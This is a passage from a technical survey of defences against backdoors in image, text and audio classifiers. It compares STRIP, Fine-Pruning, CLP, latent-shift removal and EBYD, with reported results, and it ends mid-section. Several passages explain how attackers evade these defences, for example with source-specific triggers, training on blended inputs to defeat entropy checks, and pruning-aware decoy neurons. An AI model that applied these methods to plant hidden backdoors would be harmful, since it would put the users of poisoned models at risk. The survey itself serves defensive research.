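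To choose the threshold, the defender needs clean samples but no triggered ones. Gao, Kim and colleagues compute $H$ for 2,000 clean inputs and sort the values. For a false rejection rate (FRR, the share of clean inputs flagged by mistake) of 1%, they use the 20th-lowest value as the threshold. A defender who has never seen the trigger cannot measure the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of triggered inputs that pass. A carmaker with 300 trusted photographs could follow the same procedure, but at an FRR of 1% its threshold would depend on the third-lowest value alone.

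The check is fairly fast because the model can process the copies together. Checking a road sign with $N = 10$ copies took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. A film review needed 20 copies, and checking it took 49 milliseconds instead of 12.

### What has to change for text and audio

The entropy formula and the threshold procedure work for any classifier that returns class probabilities. The disturbance has to suit the format.

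For images, Gao, Kim and colleagues superimpose a randomly chosen picture on each copy of the input. The picture can come from a different task. The detector still made no errors when they perturbed CIFAR10 photographs with road signs, and vice versa. For audio, they add a randomly chosen recording to the input, sample by sample.

For text, STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of the words in each copy of the input. For each copy, it draws another text from the clean samples and ranks that text's words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are common in that text but rare elsewhere. It then puts the highest-ranked words at randomly chosen positions in the copy, replacing the words there. For example, most of the words in a review of a war film might be replaced with words like "wedding", "hilarious" and "bride".

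Perturbing text this way is more likely to remove a trigger than blending images is. A sticker remains faintly visible in every blended picture, but each word remains in only 30% of the perturbed copies. The film-review backdoor in these experiments used seven trigger words in 100-word texts, so an average copy keeps about two of them, and more than nine in ten copies keep at least one. A one-word trigger would be missing from 70% of the copies, and nothing in those copies would activate the backdoor.

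The IMDB film reviews also needed a second change because they have only two classes. If the replacement words in a positive review come from another positive review, the model stays confident even without a trigger. Gao, Kim and colleagues therefore check the model's prediction first and draw the new words only from reviews of the opposite class. At an FRR of 3%, this reduced the FAR from 10.3% to 2.05%. Unlike the basic method, this requires the defender to know the class of each clean review or accept the model's prediction of it.

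Even the version for audio may need more work than simple addition. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, object that adding recordings without regard to their strength disturbs quiet and loud inputs to different degrees. Their variant, S-STRIP, multiplies the added recording $p$ by a factor $\alpha$ that produces a chosen signal-to-noise ratio of $q$ decibels relative to the input $x$:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x(t)^2}{10^{q/10}\,\sum_t p(t)^2}}$$

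At $q = 0$ the input and the added recording have equal energy, and a higher $q$ makes the recording weaker relative to the input. The defender has to choose this extra setting, which applies only to signals that have a loudness.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors in spiking neural networks, which process streams of timed events, and includes two versions of STRIP. One version averages each stream over time before blending. This discards the timing of the events, so that version could not detect a trigger that consists only of when events occur.

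Gao, Kim and colleagues call STRIP-ViTA "multi-domain", which fits the definition used here. They also describe it as independent of the task domain, which is true only of its scoring.

### The 2019 results

Gao, Kim and colleagues planted one backdoor in each of nine classifiers. The image triggers were patches, the text triggers were seven or ten words at fixed positions, and the audio trigger was a burst of random noise. ASR was at least 98.36% in every case. The image classifiers were convolutional networks (ResNet20 and ResNet44). The text classifiers used either an LSTM, which processes words in order, or a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN). The audio classifiers used either a 1D CNN on the sound wave or a 2D CNN on a spectrogram, which shows the sound's frequencies over time.

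| Data and model | Classes | Threshold at 1% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 3% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs, ResNet20 | 10 | 0.2524 | 0% | 0% (at 2% FRR) |
| CIFAR10 photographs, ResNet44 | 10 | 0.2112 | 0% | 0% |
| Road signs, ResNet20 | 43 | 0.0833 | 0% | 0% (at 2% FRR) |
| Road signs, ResNet44 | 43 | 0.0344 | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews, LSTM, words from both classes | 2 | 0.1373 | 24.0% | 10.3% |
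| Film reviews, LSTM, words from opposite class | 2 | 0.2554 | 7.10% | 2.05% |
| Consumer complaints, LSTM | 10 | 0.4256 | 19.6% | 3.50% |
| Consumer complaints, 1D CNN | 10 | 0.3696 | 6.10% | 0.15% |
| Spoken digits, 1D CNN | 10 | 0.0357 | 7.10% | 5.30% |
| Spoken digits, 2D CNN | 10 | 0.0184 | 7.80% | 5.45% |

The detector made no errors on these images, but it made some on text and audio, especially when the FRR was low. If it were set to reject only 1% of clean complaints, it would let through almost a fifth of the triggered ones sent to the LSTM.

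Some triggered recordings that passed were harmless because the model did not assign them to the attacker's class. Excluding them reduces the FAR at 3% FRR from 5.30% to 3.55% for the 1D CNN, but it stays at 5.45% for the 2D CNN.

The paper's abstract gives average FARs of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at an FRR of 3%, but the individual rows are a safer guide because they do not average to these figures. The text rows average 1.9%, counting only the better method for film reviews, and the audio rows average 4.5% even without the harmless recordings. The 1.1% equals the mean of the film review result and the 1D CNN's result on complaints, leaving out the LSTM, which did worse on complaints. The 3.55% matches the result for the better audio model alone. Gao, Kim and colleagues repeated both averages in the abstract of the 2022 journal version.

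The 2019 abstract also states that the detector can always achieve 0% on images. But in one of the paper's own tests, which used a backdoored model that the Neural Cleanse team released, the FAR was 7.30% at an FRR of 3%. The attack success rate on that model was 97.44%, slightly lower than on the others, and the journal abstract adds that the 0% depends on a strong attack success rate.

Each model needs its own calibration. The classifiers of photographs, complaints and spoken digits all have ten classes, yet their thresholds at 1% FRR range from 0.0184 to 0.4256. The detector would flag the earlier input with $H = 0.11$ on the photograph and complaint models, but pass it on both speech models. Changing only the architecture can also change the threshold, which for road signs was more than twice as high with 20 layers as with 44. The defender therefore needs new clean samples for each task.

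A few unusual clean samples can make the detection threshold too low. Gao, Kim and colleagues planted ten backdoors, one for each class, in a single complaints model. At an FRR of 0.5% or 1%, the FAR for some triggers was very high because a handful of clean complaints had extremely low entropy, which lowered the threshold. At an FRR of 5%, the FAR was below 3% for all ten triggers.

STRIP handled large triggers and many infected classes better than Neural Cleanse, which struggled with both. Gao, Xu and colleagues covered the whole of each CIFAR10 photograph with a semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture as a trigger, and STRIP separated clean from triggered inputs without error. When each of the ten classes had its own trigger, STRIP again made no errors for most classes, and its worst FAR was 0.1%.

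### Triggers that evade it

The detector depends on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the input. An attacker can evade it by making the backdoor respond to the trigger only in certain source classes. Gao, Xu and colleagues built such a model on CIFAR10. With the trigger present, the model classified pictures from seven classes, including aeroplanes, cats and dogs, as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but did so for only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. When STRIP blends a triggered dog with a ship, the result may no longer look enough like a dog to activate the backdoor. The entropies of clean and triggered inputs still had different distributions, but a defender without triggered samples could not determine where to set the detection threshold. Both STRIP papers leave this as an open problem.

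Triggers designed for a single input pose a similar difficulty. Gao, Xu and colleagues exclude them, arguing that an attacker interested in single inputs would do better with an adversarial example, which changes the input and requires no access to the training data or the model. This is a reasonable guess about some attackers, but it does not help a defender against an attacker who uses such triggers anyway.

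An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train a model to evade it. Gao, Xu and colleagues superimposed clean pictures on poisoned ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The model learned to give uncertain predictions for blended pictures that contained the trigger, while its attack success rate remained at 99.95%. Clean and triggered inputs then had similar entropies, but those of clean inputs were always above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32. The defender could therefore tell that something was wrong with the model, though not which inputs contained the trigger. The researchers did not test an attack that also kept the entropies of clean inputs normal.

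Weak triggers are also harder to detect. In the complaints model, a one-word trigger had an ASR of only 69.86%, and the FAR fell as Gao, Kim and colleagues lengthened the trigger to as many as 15 words. They argue that an attacker who settles for a weaker trigger gives up the main benefit of a backdoor. They conclude that the detector will succeed whenever a trigger works on any input and has a high ASR, but later tests by other groups do not support this.

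### Independent tests on images and speech

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, compared STRIP with their own detector on about 400 backdoored image classifiers. They used many more kinds of trigger than the 2019 papers, including patches in different places, noise, Instagram filters and smooth patterns over the whole picture. Average ASR was above 95% on each of the four image collections. At its suggested threshold, STRIP caught the following shares of inputs with fixed triggers:

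| Images | Caught by STRIP | Caught by MISA | Clean images flagged by STRIP | Clean images flagged by MISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 49.8% | 90.8% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 71.9% | 97.6% | 0.6% | 27.7% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 87.8% | 98.6% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 26.2% | 99.3% | 0.0% | 18.7% |

The road-sign result is the most striking, because STRIP had made no errors on the same dataset in 2019. Kiourti and colleagues found that the blending step caused errors in two ways. When the clean picture they added was white where the trigger was, the trigger disappeared. In other cases the blend looked like neither picture, and the model put it in an unrelated class. Triggers near the main object could also give triggered inputs higher entropy than clean ones, whereas STRIP relies on triggered inputs having lower entropy.

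The comparison somewhat favours MISA. With the FRR set to 1%, STRIP should have flagged about one clean road sign in a hundred, but it flagged almost none, so its threshold was probably too low. MISA also raised far more false alarms on three of the four collections. However, Kiourti and colleagues varied the thresholds of both detectors and found that STRIP would have performed poorly on digits and road signs at any setting. MISA needs access to the network's weights because it identifies the features that most influenced a prediction and tests whether they also change the class of clean pictures. It took about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

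STRIP looks better in tests on speech, but these tests also show which triggers it misses. *EmoBack* (2024) uses a speaker's emotional tone to activate a backdoor in speaker-identification models. STRIP-ViTA could achieve a low FAR on this backdoor only with a very high FRR, and the paper suggests that the detector works better on fixed sounds than on triggers that vary with the speech.

The 2026 paper *STEP* supports this with tests of STRIP on a model that recognises 251 speakers, using ten blends per input and seven attacks with ASRs between 95.8% and 100%. STRIP's AUC was at least 99.97% for a fixed tone, an ultrasonic tone and an everyday sound, which the attacker adds to the recording. It was 91.61% for a trigger that alters the spectrum, 88.42% for one that changes the style of the whole recording, and about 76% for emotional speech and for the echo of a particular room. For each of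 these last two attacks, STRIP misclassified about 30% of clean inputs and 30% of triggered inputs at the threshold where the two error rates were equal. Both attacks had an ASR above 97%, so weak triggers cannot explain the failures. An echo that affects the whole recording may be lost when someone else's voice is mixed in.

STEP's own detector addresses this with a second check. Besides mixing in other voices, it applies changes that should not affect who is speaking, such as mild noise, a different room echo or a slight change of speed. An artificial trigger often stops working under these changes, so the model's answer changes even though the speaker is the same. The detector's average AUC was 97.92%, against 90.39% for STRIP, and it needs only the model's top label, whereas STRIP needs probabilities. However, these results were reported by STEP's developers, whose method competes with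 STRIP, and they depend on changes specific to sound, which make the detector more specialised.

The same experiments show that a disturbance suited to a format can still fail if the model's preprocessing undoes it. SCALE-UP, the detector that amplifies the input, did no better than chance on any of the seven attacks. Speech models commonly adjust every recording to a standard volume first, which cancels the amplification. On another speech model without that step, SCALE-UP's AUC was above 98%.

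### Models that do not choose a class

The entropy formula takes one list of class probabilities per input. An object detector produces a list for each box it draws, and blending in another picture can add or remove boxes. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) tested STRIP on object detectors as one of five comparison methods, and the paper's own method, TRACE, outperformed all five. TRACE had an average AUC of 0.897 over 42 backdoored models, so even a method designed for the task makes a fair number of errors.

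STRIP-ViTA does not define a score for models that write text. A defender could compute the entropy of each generated word, but replacing 70% of a prompt changes what a correct answer would be, and many of a fluent model's words may have low entropy with or without a trigger. Researchers have instead built separate detectors for language, such as ONION, which filters suspicious words out of the input, and BEAT, which probes large language models through their outputs.

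## Pruning and fine-tuning, compared on images, text and audio

A run-time detector such as STRIP-ViTA leaves the backdoor in the model, so it has to check every input while the model is in use. A defender who can edit the weights can instead try to remove the backdoor once. Two simple methods are pruning, which deletes some of the network's neurons, and fine-tuning on clean samples. Neither requires a guess about the trigger, and both change the weights rather than the input, so they look like good candidates for a defence that works on any input format.

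### Fine-Pruning

Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their sign classifier that were active only when a trigger was in the picture. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on this observation. Each neuron in their networks computes

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the output of the previous layer, $w$ is the neuron's weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. A neuron is dormant on an input if $a$ is zero. The defender runs clean samples through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the quietest. The deleting stops when ACC has fallen by a set amount, which was 4% in these experiments.

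Pruning first removes neurons that do nothing for either clean or triggered inputs. It then removes neurons that only the backdoor uses, which lowers the attack success rate (ASR). Further pruning would damage the classification of clean inputs. In the three backdoored models that Liu and colleagues tested, ASR dropped sharply only after they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. Pruning reduced ASR from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a spoken-digit recogniser, and from 98% to 35% on a road-sign detector.

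An attacker who expects pruning can evade it by pruning the network first, training the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restoring the deleted neurons with lower biases so that they stay dormant. The defender then prunes these decoys and leaves the backdoor intact. Against this attack on the speech model, the defender had to give up 55% of accuracy to get the attack success rate as low as before.

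Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. Training adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the loss. If $w \cdot x + b$ is negative for every clean sample, a small change in $w$ alters nothing, so fine-tuning leaves a dormant backdoor neuron as it was. It does better when the backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour, which is what the pruning-aware attacker arranges. Fine-Pruning therefore prunes first and fine-tunes afterwards. The ASRs were:

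| Model | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

ACC never fell by more than 0.2 points. The road-sign figures are high partly because any wrong answer on a triggered sign, including an ordinary mistake, counts as a success for that attacker.

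The speech result is weaker evidence that the defence works across formats than it first appears, because the model was probably classifying spectrograms as images. The model was AlexNet, a network designed for photographs, and its first layer takes two-dimensional input with three channels, like the red, green and blue of a picture. Liu and colleagues did not test a text model, and wrote that they could not be sure the defence would work on other architectures, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing.

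### Pruning without any data

Fine-Pruning needs labelled clean samples both to decide when to stop pruning and to retrain the network. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) proposed CLP, which needs none. It scores each channel (the output of one filter in a convolutional layer). A trigger is a small change to the input that has a large effect on the output, so Zheng and colleagues expected some channels in a backdoored network to be unusually sensitive to small changes.

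The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. The exact value is hard to compute for a deep network, but an upper limit follows from the weights. A layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches any change by at most its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, and the step $\max(0, \cdot)$ never makes a difference larger. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, with weights $w_k^{(l)}$, this gives:

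$$\lVert F_k^{(l)} \rVert_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

Suppose the first layer magnifies any change in its input by a factor of at most 2, and a channel in the second layer has weights $(2, -1, 2)$, a vector of length 3. The channel's bound is $2 \times 3 = 6$, so a change of size 0.1 in the input can change this channel's output by at most 0.6. Another channel in the second layer, with weights $(0, 1, 0)$, has a bound of $2 \times 1 = 2$. The factor from the first layer is the same for both, so CLP can omit it and compare 3 with 1.

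For a convolutional channel, CLP arranges the filter's weights as a matrix $W_k^{(l)}$ and uses its spectral norm as the score. This is much quicker than computing the norm of the full convolution, but it is an approximation, so the score is no longer a strict bound. CLP then deletes the channel if

$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)}) > \mu^{(l)} + u\, s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer, and the defender chooses $u$. Take a layer of 64 channels in which 32 score 0.9, 31 score 1.1 and one scores 2.0. The mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation 0.16, so with $u = 3$ the limit is 1.49 and CLP deletes the last channel. If that channel had scored 1.3, the limit would have been 1.32 and the channel would have stayed.

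Zheng and colleagues checked whether the backdoor uses the sensitive channels by backdooring a model themselves. They measured each channel's trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference in its output with and without the trigger. Most channels with an extreme TAC also had an abnormally high bound on their sensitivity. A defender cannot measure TAC directly because they don't have the trigger.

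On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, and ACC fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and ACC fell by about one percentage point. CLP took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The setting $u$ is hard to choose, though. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. They recommend 3 to 4 for most architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. A defender with no data cannot measure ACC, so they cannot tell whether the value they chose has badly damaged the model.

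A later test by another group suggests that this happens. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) ran CLP on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, using the same type of network as Zheng and colleagues. Average ASR was 29.33% and ACC fell to 75.73%. On WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, CLP left a model with an ACC of 10.23% and an ASR of 100%, so the model put nearly every picture in the attacker's class. Zheng and colleagues had reported an ACC of 94.06% and an ASR of 0.56% for the same attack. Differences in training or settings may explain the gap, but a defender without data would not know which outcome to expect.

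CLP uses no inputs or labels, so it avoids most of the ways a defence can depend on format. It still depends on architecture, because it scores channels in convolutional networks. Zheng and colleagues tested it only on images.

### Seven defences on three formats

*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that runs attacks and defences on images, text and audio through one pipeline. Four of its eleven datasets are images (CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, road signs and faces), four are text (two of film reviews, one of news and one of encyclopaedia topics) and three are audio (spoken commands, music genres and speakers). Of its 17 attacks, eight are for images, five for text and four for audio.

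The published comparison, by Yu and colleagues, uses one model and one dataset per format: a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for images, the transformer BERT trained on SST-2 (film-review sentences in two classes) for text, and a small convolutional network trained on SpeechCommands (35 classes of spoken words) for audio. They attacked each model in four ways and poisoned 10% of the training data. The image attacks were BadNets, WaNet, BPP (which reduces the number of colours) and SSBA (which makes a different trigger for each picture). The text triggers were inserted words, an inserted sentence, words tied to poisoned weights, and a particular sentence structure. The audio attacks were Blend, DABA, an ultrasonic tone and GIS (which changes the style of the recording).

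Five of the seven defences have results on all three formats: fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ABL, STRIP and activation clustering. CLP has results on images and audio, and Neural Cleanse on images only. ABL works during training, when it tries to identify poisoned samples and make the model unlearn them, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it.

The results below are averages over the attacks on each format, for the defences that produce a repaired model. The ABL audio and Neural Cleanse averages cover three attacks each, because the fourth has no result.

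| Defence | Images: ACC | Images: ASR | Audio: ACC | Audio: ASR | Text: ACC | Text: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 94.3% | 88.9% | 93.3% | 86.1% | 98.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.7% | 5.5% | 90.4% | 8.4% | 79.1% | 29.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 58.9% | 14.4% | 57.0% | 16.4% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| CLP | 49.9% | 20.5% | 88.9% | 93.3% | – | – |
| ABL | 41.0% | 0.4% | 37.5% | 72.8% | 46.3% | 44.6% |
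| Neural Cleanse | 49.2% | 2.8% | – | – | – | – |

The defences rank differently on each format. By ASR alone, ABL is the best defence on images, worse than both fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning on audio, and between them on text. On images, however, it also reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half. Fine-tuning is the only defence that reduced ASR substantially on every format and left a usable model each time, but it lowered ACC by seven points on text, and ASR was still 49.8% for the attack on BERT's weights.

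Fine-Pruning failed completely on text. ACC was 50.92% after each of the four attacks, and ASR was either 0% or 100%. With two classes, a model that gives every sentence the same label produces these figures. The one ASR of 0% is therefore not a success, because the model just happened to give every sentence the label that the attacker did not want.

CLP's audio figures are within 0.01 points of the undefended models' for every attack, so it apparently deleted almost nothing. Yu and colleagues attribute the limits of both pruning methods to their reliance on batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel's output and that BERT does not have. That reliance is partly due to how Yu and colleagues implemented the methods. The 2018 version of Fine-Pruning deletes neurons from a convolutional layer, and Zheng and colleagues treat batch normalisation as a special case, merging it with the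 convolution before it. Someone could adapt either method to BERT's layers, but because the procedure has to change with the architecture, pruning is a multi-domain defence by the definitions used here.

ASR also does not measure all of the remaining damage. Of the recordings with the GIS trigger, the fine-tuned model assigned only 1.6% to the attacker's class, but it classified just 16.9% correctly. The change of style may itself make the words hard to recognise, but users would still get wrong answers.

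The other two defences are detectors. STRIP detected 86% of triggered sentences, 57% of triggered images and 48% of triggered recordings, whereas Gao and colleagues had found it most reliable on images. Activation clustering groups the network's internal activations to find poisoned samples. Its results were similar on all three formats, but the published scores imply that only about 9% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. Flagging samples at random would do about as well when a tenth of them are poisoned.

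These comparisons need care because the dataset, the model and the attacks all change along with the format, so a difference between columns may have little to do with sound or language. The image classifiers were also poor, with an ACC of about 78%, whereas Zheng and colleagues' undefended models reached 94% on the same images.

Changing the data within one format could affect results as much as changing the format. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiments with a quarter of the training labels randomly altered, and Fine-Pruning did much better on images, with an average ACC of 77.1% and an ASR of 2.2%. When they instead added noise to a quarter of the images, the ASR of WaNet after fine-tuning rose from 9.0% to 62.6%. Because the results are this unstable, a method's failure to run on BERT is a more reliable finding than a ten-point gap between images and audio.

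### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the network

Fine-Pruning uses low activity on clean samples as a proxy for TAC, and CLP uses large weights. Iwahana and colleagues argue that both proxies are inaccurate. In November 2025 they proposed estimating TAC from clean samples in the latent representation, the list of numbers $\hat{x}$ that the network passes to its final layer.

The final layer has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the model picks the class with the highest score $w_k^\top \hat{x}$ (plus a bias, which their search ignores). For each class, the method finds the smallest single shift $s_k$ that moves all the clean samples into that class:

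$$s_k^* = \arg\min_{s}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i + s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

This is close to the idea behind Neural Cleanse, but the search never goes back to the input, so it needs no mask, pattern or stamping formula. The problem is also convex, so a standard solver can find the best answer. Suppose there is only one rival class $j$, its score exceeds that of class $k$ by at most 3 on any clean sample, and $w_k - w_j$ has length 1.5. The smallest shift then has length $3/1.5 = 2$. If a backdoor reduces the largest gap to 1.2, a shift of length 0.8 is enough.

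The method standardises the lengths of the shifts by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It takes a class as the attacker's target if the result is below a threshold $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10, where $\alpha$ was −2.0, the lowest value was −1.48 in a clean model and between −2.92 and −2.35 in six backdoored ones. The shift for the target class $p$ also correlated strongly with the real TAC. The defender then fine-tunes the model with a second term in the loss:

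$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\text{softmax}(W_L^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_p^*) + b),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $W_L$ holds the final layer's weight vectors and $b$ its biases. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean samples. The second trains it to classify samples correctly after the shift, so a trigger with the same internal effect no longer changes the predicted class.

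Iwahana and colleagues tested the method on three image collections, with clean samples equal to 5% of the training set. Averaged over six attacks on a ResNet-18, it performed as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10: ACC | CIFAR-10: ASR | Road signs: ACC | Road signs: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.73% | 99.71% | 94.23% | 98.95% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.48% | 19.57% | 94.83% | 65.36% |
| CLP | 75.73% | 29.33% | 80.75% | 51.96% |
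| FT-SAM | 92.86% | 2.02% | 94.57% | 34.09% |
| SAU | 89.96% | 1.14% | 92.85% | 0.09% |
| Latent-shift method | 92.24% | 2.43% | 93.94% | 2.39% |

FT-SAM and SAU are more elaborate forms of fine-tuning that do not try to identify backdoor neurons. On the paper's combined measure of ASR and ACC, FT-SAM did slightly better than the new method on CIFAR-10, and SAU did slightly better on road signs. The new method came first on Tiny ImageNet and, with a larger network, on CIFAR-10. Its main advantage is consistency. Fine-Pruning, by contrast, reduced the ASR of WaNet on CIFAR-10 to 0.79% but left that of BadNets at 100%.

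The method works on latent vectors, so it could run on a speech or text classifier in much the same way, but Iwahana and colleagues tried neither. Its test for the target class needs at least six classes before any value can fall below −2.0, so, like the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, it can never flag anything in a two-class sentiment classifier. The method also assumes that the attacker has a single target class, and the defender has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each dataset. On Tiny ImageNet $\alpha$ was −3.5, and $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 across the three datasets.

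### When the clean samples come from somewhere else

All of these removal methods except CLP need clean samples, and most tests take them from the same source as the training data. A carmaker that buys a finished sign classifier may have photographs from a different camera or country. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this difference matters for images.

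The researchers gave each defence a set of clean samples equal in size to 5% of the training set. One set was held out from the original CIFAR-10 data. Others contained pictures with altered brightness, pictures from a generative model, and ImageNet pictures of the same classes, shrunk to the same size. The table below gives the averages for six defences against BadNets, including ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns give the results with the researchers' remedy, Guided Input Calibration (GIC).

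| Clean samples | ACC | ASR | ACC with GIC | ASR with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved from the original data | 88.2% | 0.9% | 88.7% | 0.8% |
| Altered brightness | 87.7% | 1.0% | 88.7% | 1.2% |
| Synthetic | 87.2% | 1.0% | 88.5% | 0.9% |
| External (ImageNet) | 80.1% | 0.6% | 85.5% | 0.8% |

The defences still removed this backdoor with unsuitable data, but the models became less accurate. Accuracy fell most with ordinary fine-tuning, where ACC was 88.7% using reserved data and 76.4% using external pictures. It fell by 6.3 points with ANP and 3.5 with NPD, which make smaller changes to the network. The loss can be far greater on a harder task. After FT-SAM with synthetic pictures, a Tiny ImageNet classifier had an ACC of 15.4%, whereas Zheng and colleagues' undefended models scored about 63% on that dataset.

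However, data from outside the original training set can be better for removing a backdoor. Wei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on clean pictures from the model's training set. These preserved ACC best but worked poorly against an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image, where unfamiliar data worked better. Their explanation is that the model already fits the familiar pictures, so training on them barely moves its weights away from the backdoored state. Unfamiliar pictures move the weights further, which weakens both the backdoor and, to some extent, the model's performance on its normal task.

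GIC changes the clean samples before the defence uses them. It looks for a transformation $g$ that makes the backdoored model $f$ more confident in the correct labels, while keeping each altered sample close to the original:

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_i \ell\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert g(x_i) - x_i \rVert \le \delta$$

The reasoning is that a model is most confident on inputs that resemble its training data, so raising its confidence should make the samples more like that data. In the experiments, $g$ adds a separate pattern to each picture and changes no pixel value by more than 0.1. Using a backdoored model as the guide is risky, because one way to make it confident in the attacker's class is to add something like the trigger. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change for this reason, and they found no sign of triggers in the altered pictures. With GIC, ASR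 rose by at most one percentage point for any of the six defences against BadNets, and ACC on external data rose by 1.7 to 8.6 points.

All of these tests used images, and the remedy also depends on the format. Adding a small pattern makes sense for a recording, though the limit of 0.1 would need rethinking for a sound wave, but not for the words of a sentence. Someone could alter the word embeddings instead, but would first have to decide how large a change would preserve the sentence's meaning. Fine-tuning needs no such decision, but there is no comparable measurement of how much it would reduce accuracy when the user's recordings or sentences are unsuitable.

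## Unlearning clean behaviour to expose a backdoor in image and text models

A defender can fine-tune a model on clean samples in the hope that its backdoor will fade, or use those samples to make the model unlearn its normal task and see what it still does. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Expose Before You Defend*, which presents a defence called EBYD. EBYD first alters a suspect model so that it loses its normal skill but keeps any backdoor, then applies detection and removal methods to this "exposed" model.

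### Why the backdoor should outlast the clean task

An attacker wants a backdoor to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, so the model's clean and backdoor behaviours should be fairly independent. Li and colleagues divide a backdoored model's weights into one set for the clean task and another for the backdoor, though the sets can overlap. Fine-tuning leaves dormant backdoor neurons unchanged, which also helps a defender who wants to damage everything except the backdoor.

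EBYD's main exposure technique, clean unlearning (CUL), reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on clean samples. It stops when accuracy falls below 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, or when the loss exceeds a limit $\gamma$ of 40. The published formula maximises $|\ell - \gamma|$, which taken literally would reward a loss of zero, but the accompanying description makes clear that the loss should rise.

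Li and colleagues adapted three other techniques. In the table, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication, and the sums run over clean samples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The objectives omit $\gamma$.

| Technique | What the defender changes | Objective | Average exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean unlearning (CUL) | The weights | $\max_\theta \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$ | 0.92 |
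| Adversarial weight perturbation | Small factors $\delta$ that rescale weights | $\max_\delta \sum_i \ell(f_{(1+\delta)\odot\theta}(x_i), y_i)$ | 0.88 |
| Confusion fine-tuning | The weights, using random labels $\hat{y}_i$ | $\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), \hat{y}_i)$ | 0.76 |
| Pruning | A mask $m$ of zeros and ones that deletes neurons | $\max_m \sum_i \ell(f_{m\odot\theta}(x_i), y_i)$ | 0.64 |

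Pruning here is the opposite of Fine-Pruning, since it deletes the neurons that clean samples rely on. The exposure score compares ASR and ACC, each averaged over the first few rounds of exposure:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\overline{\text{ASR}} - \overline{\text{ACC}}}{\overline{\text{ASR}}}$$

The score has a serious flaw, because a model can score highly without recognising the trigger. A CIFAR-10 classifier that called every picture an aeroplane would have an ACC of 10%. If aeroplanes were the attacker's target, its ASR would be 100% and its score 0.90, almost the same as CUL's average. The later detection steps provide better evidence that the model still recognises the trigger.

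### One model from exposure to removal

One of Li and colleagues' test models is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack whose target class is aeroplane. Before any defence, the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% and accuracy on clean images (ACC) is 90.90%. The defender has 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set.

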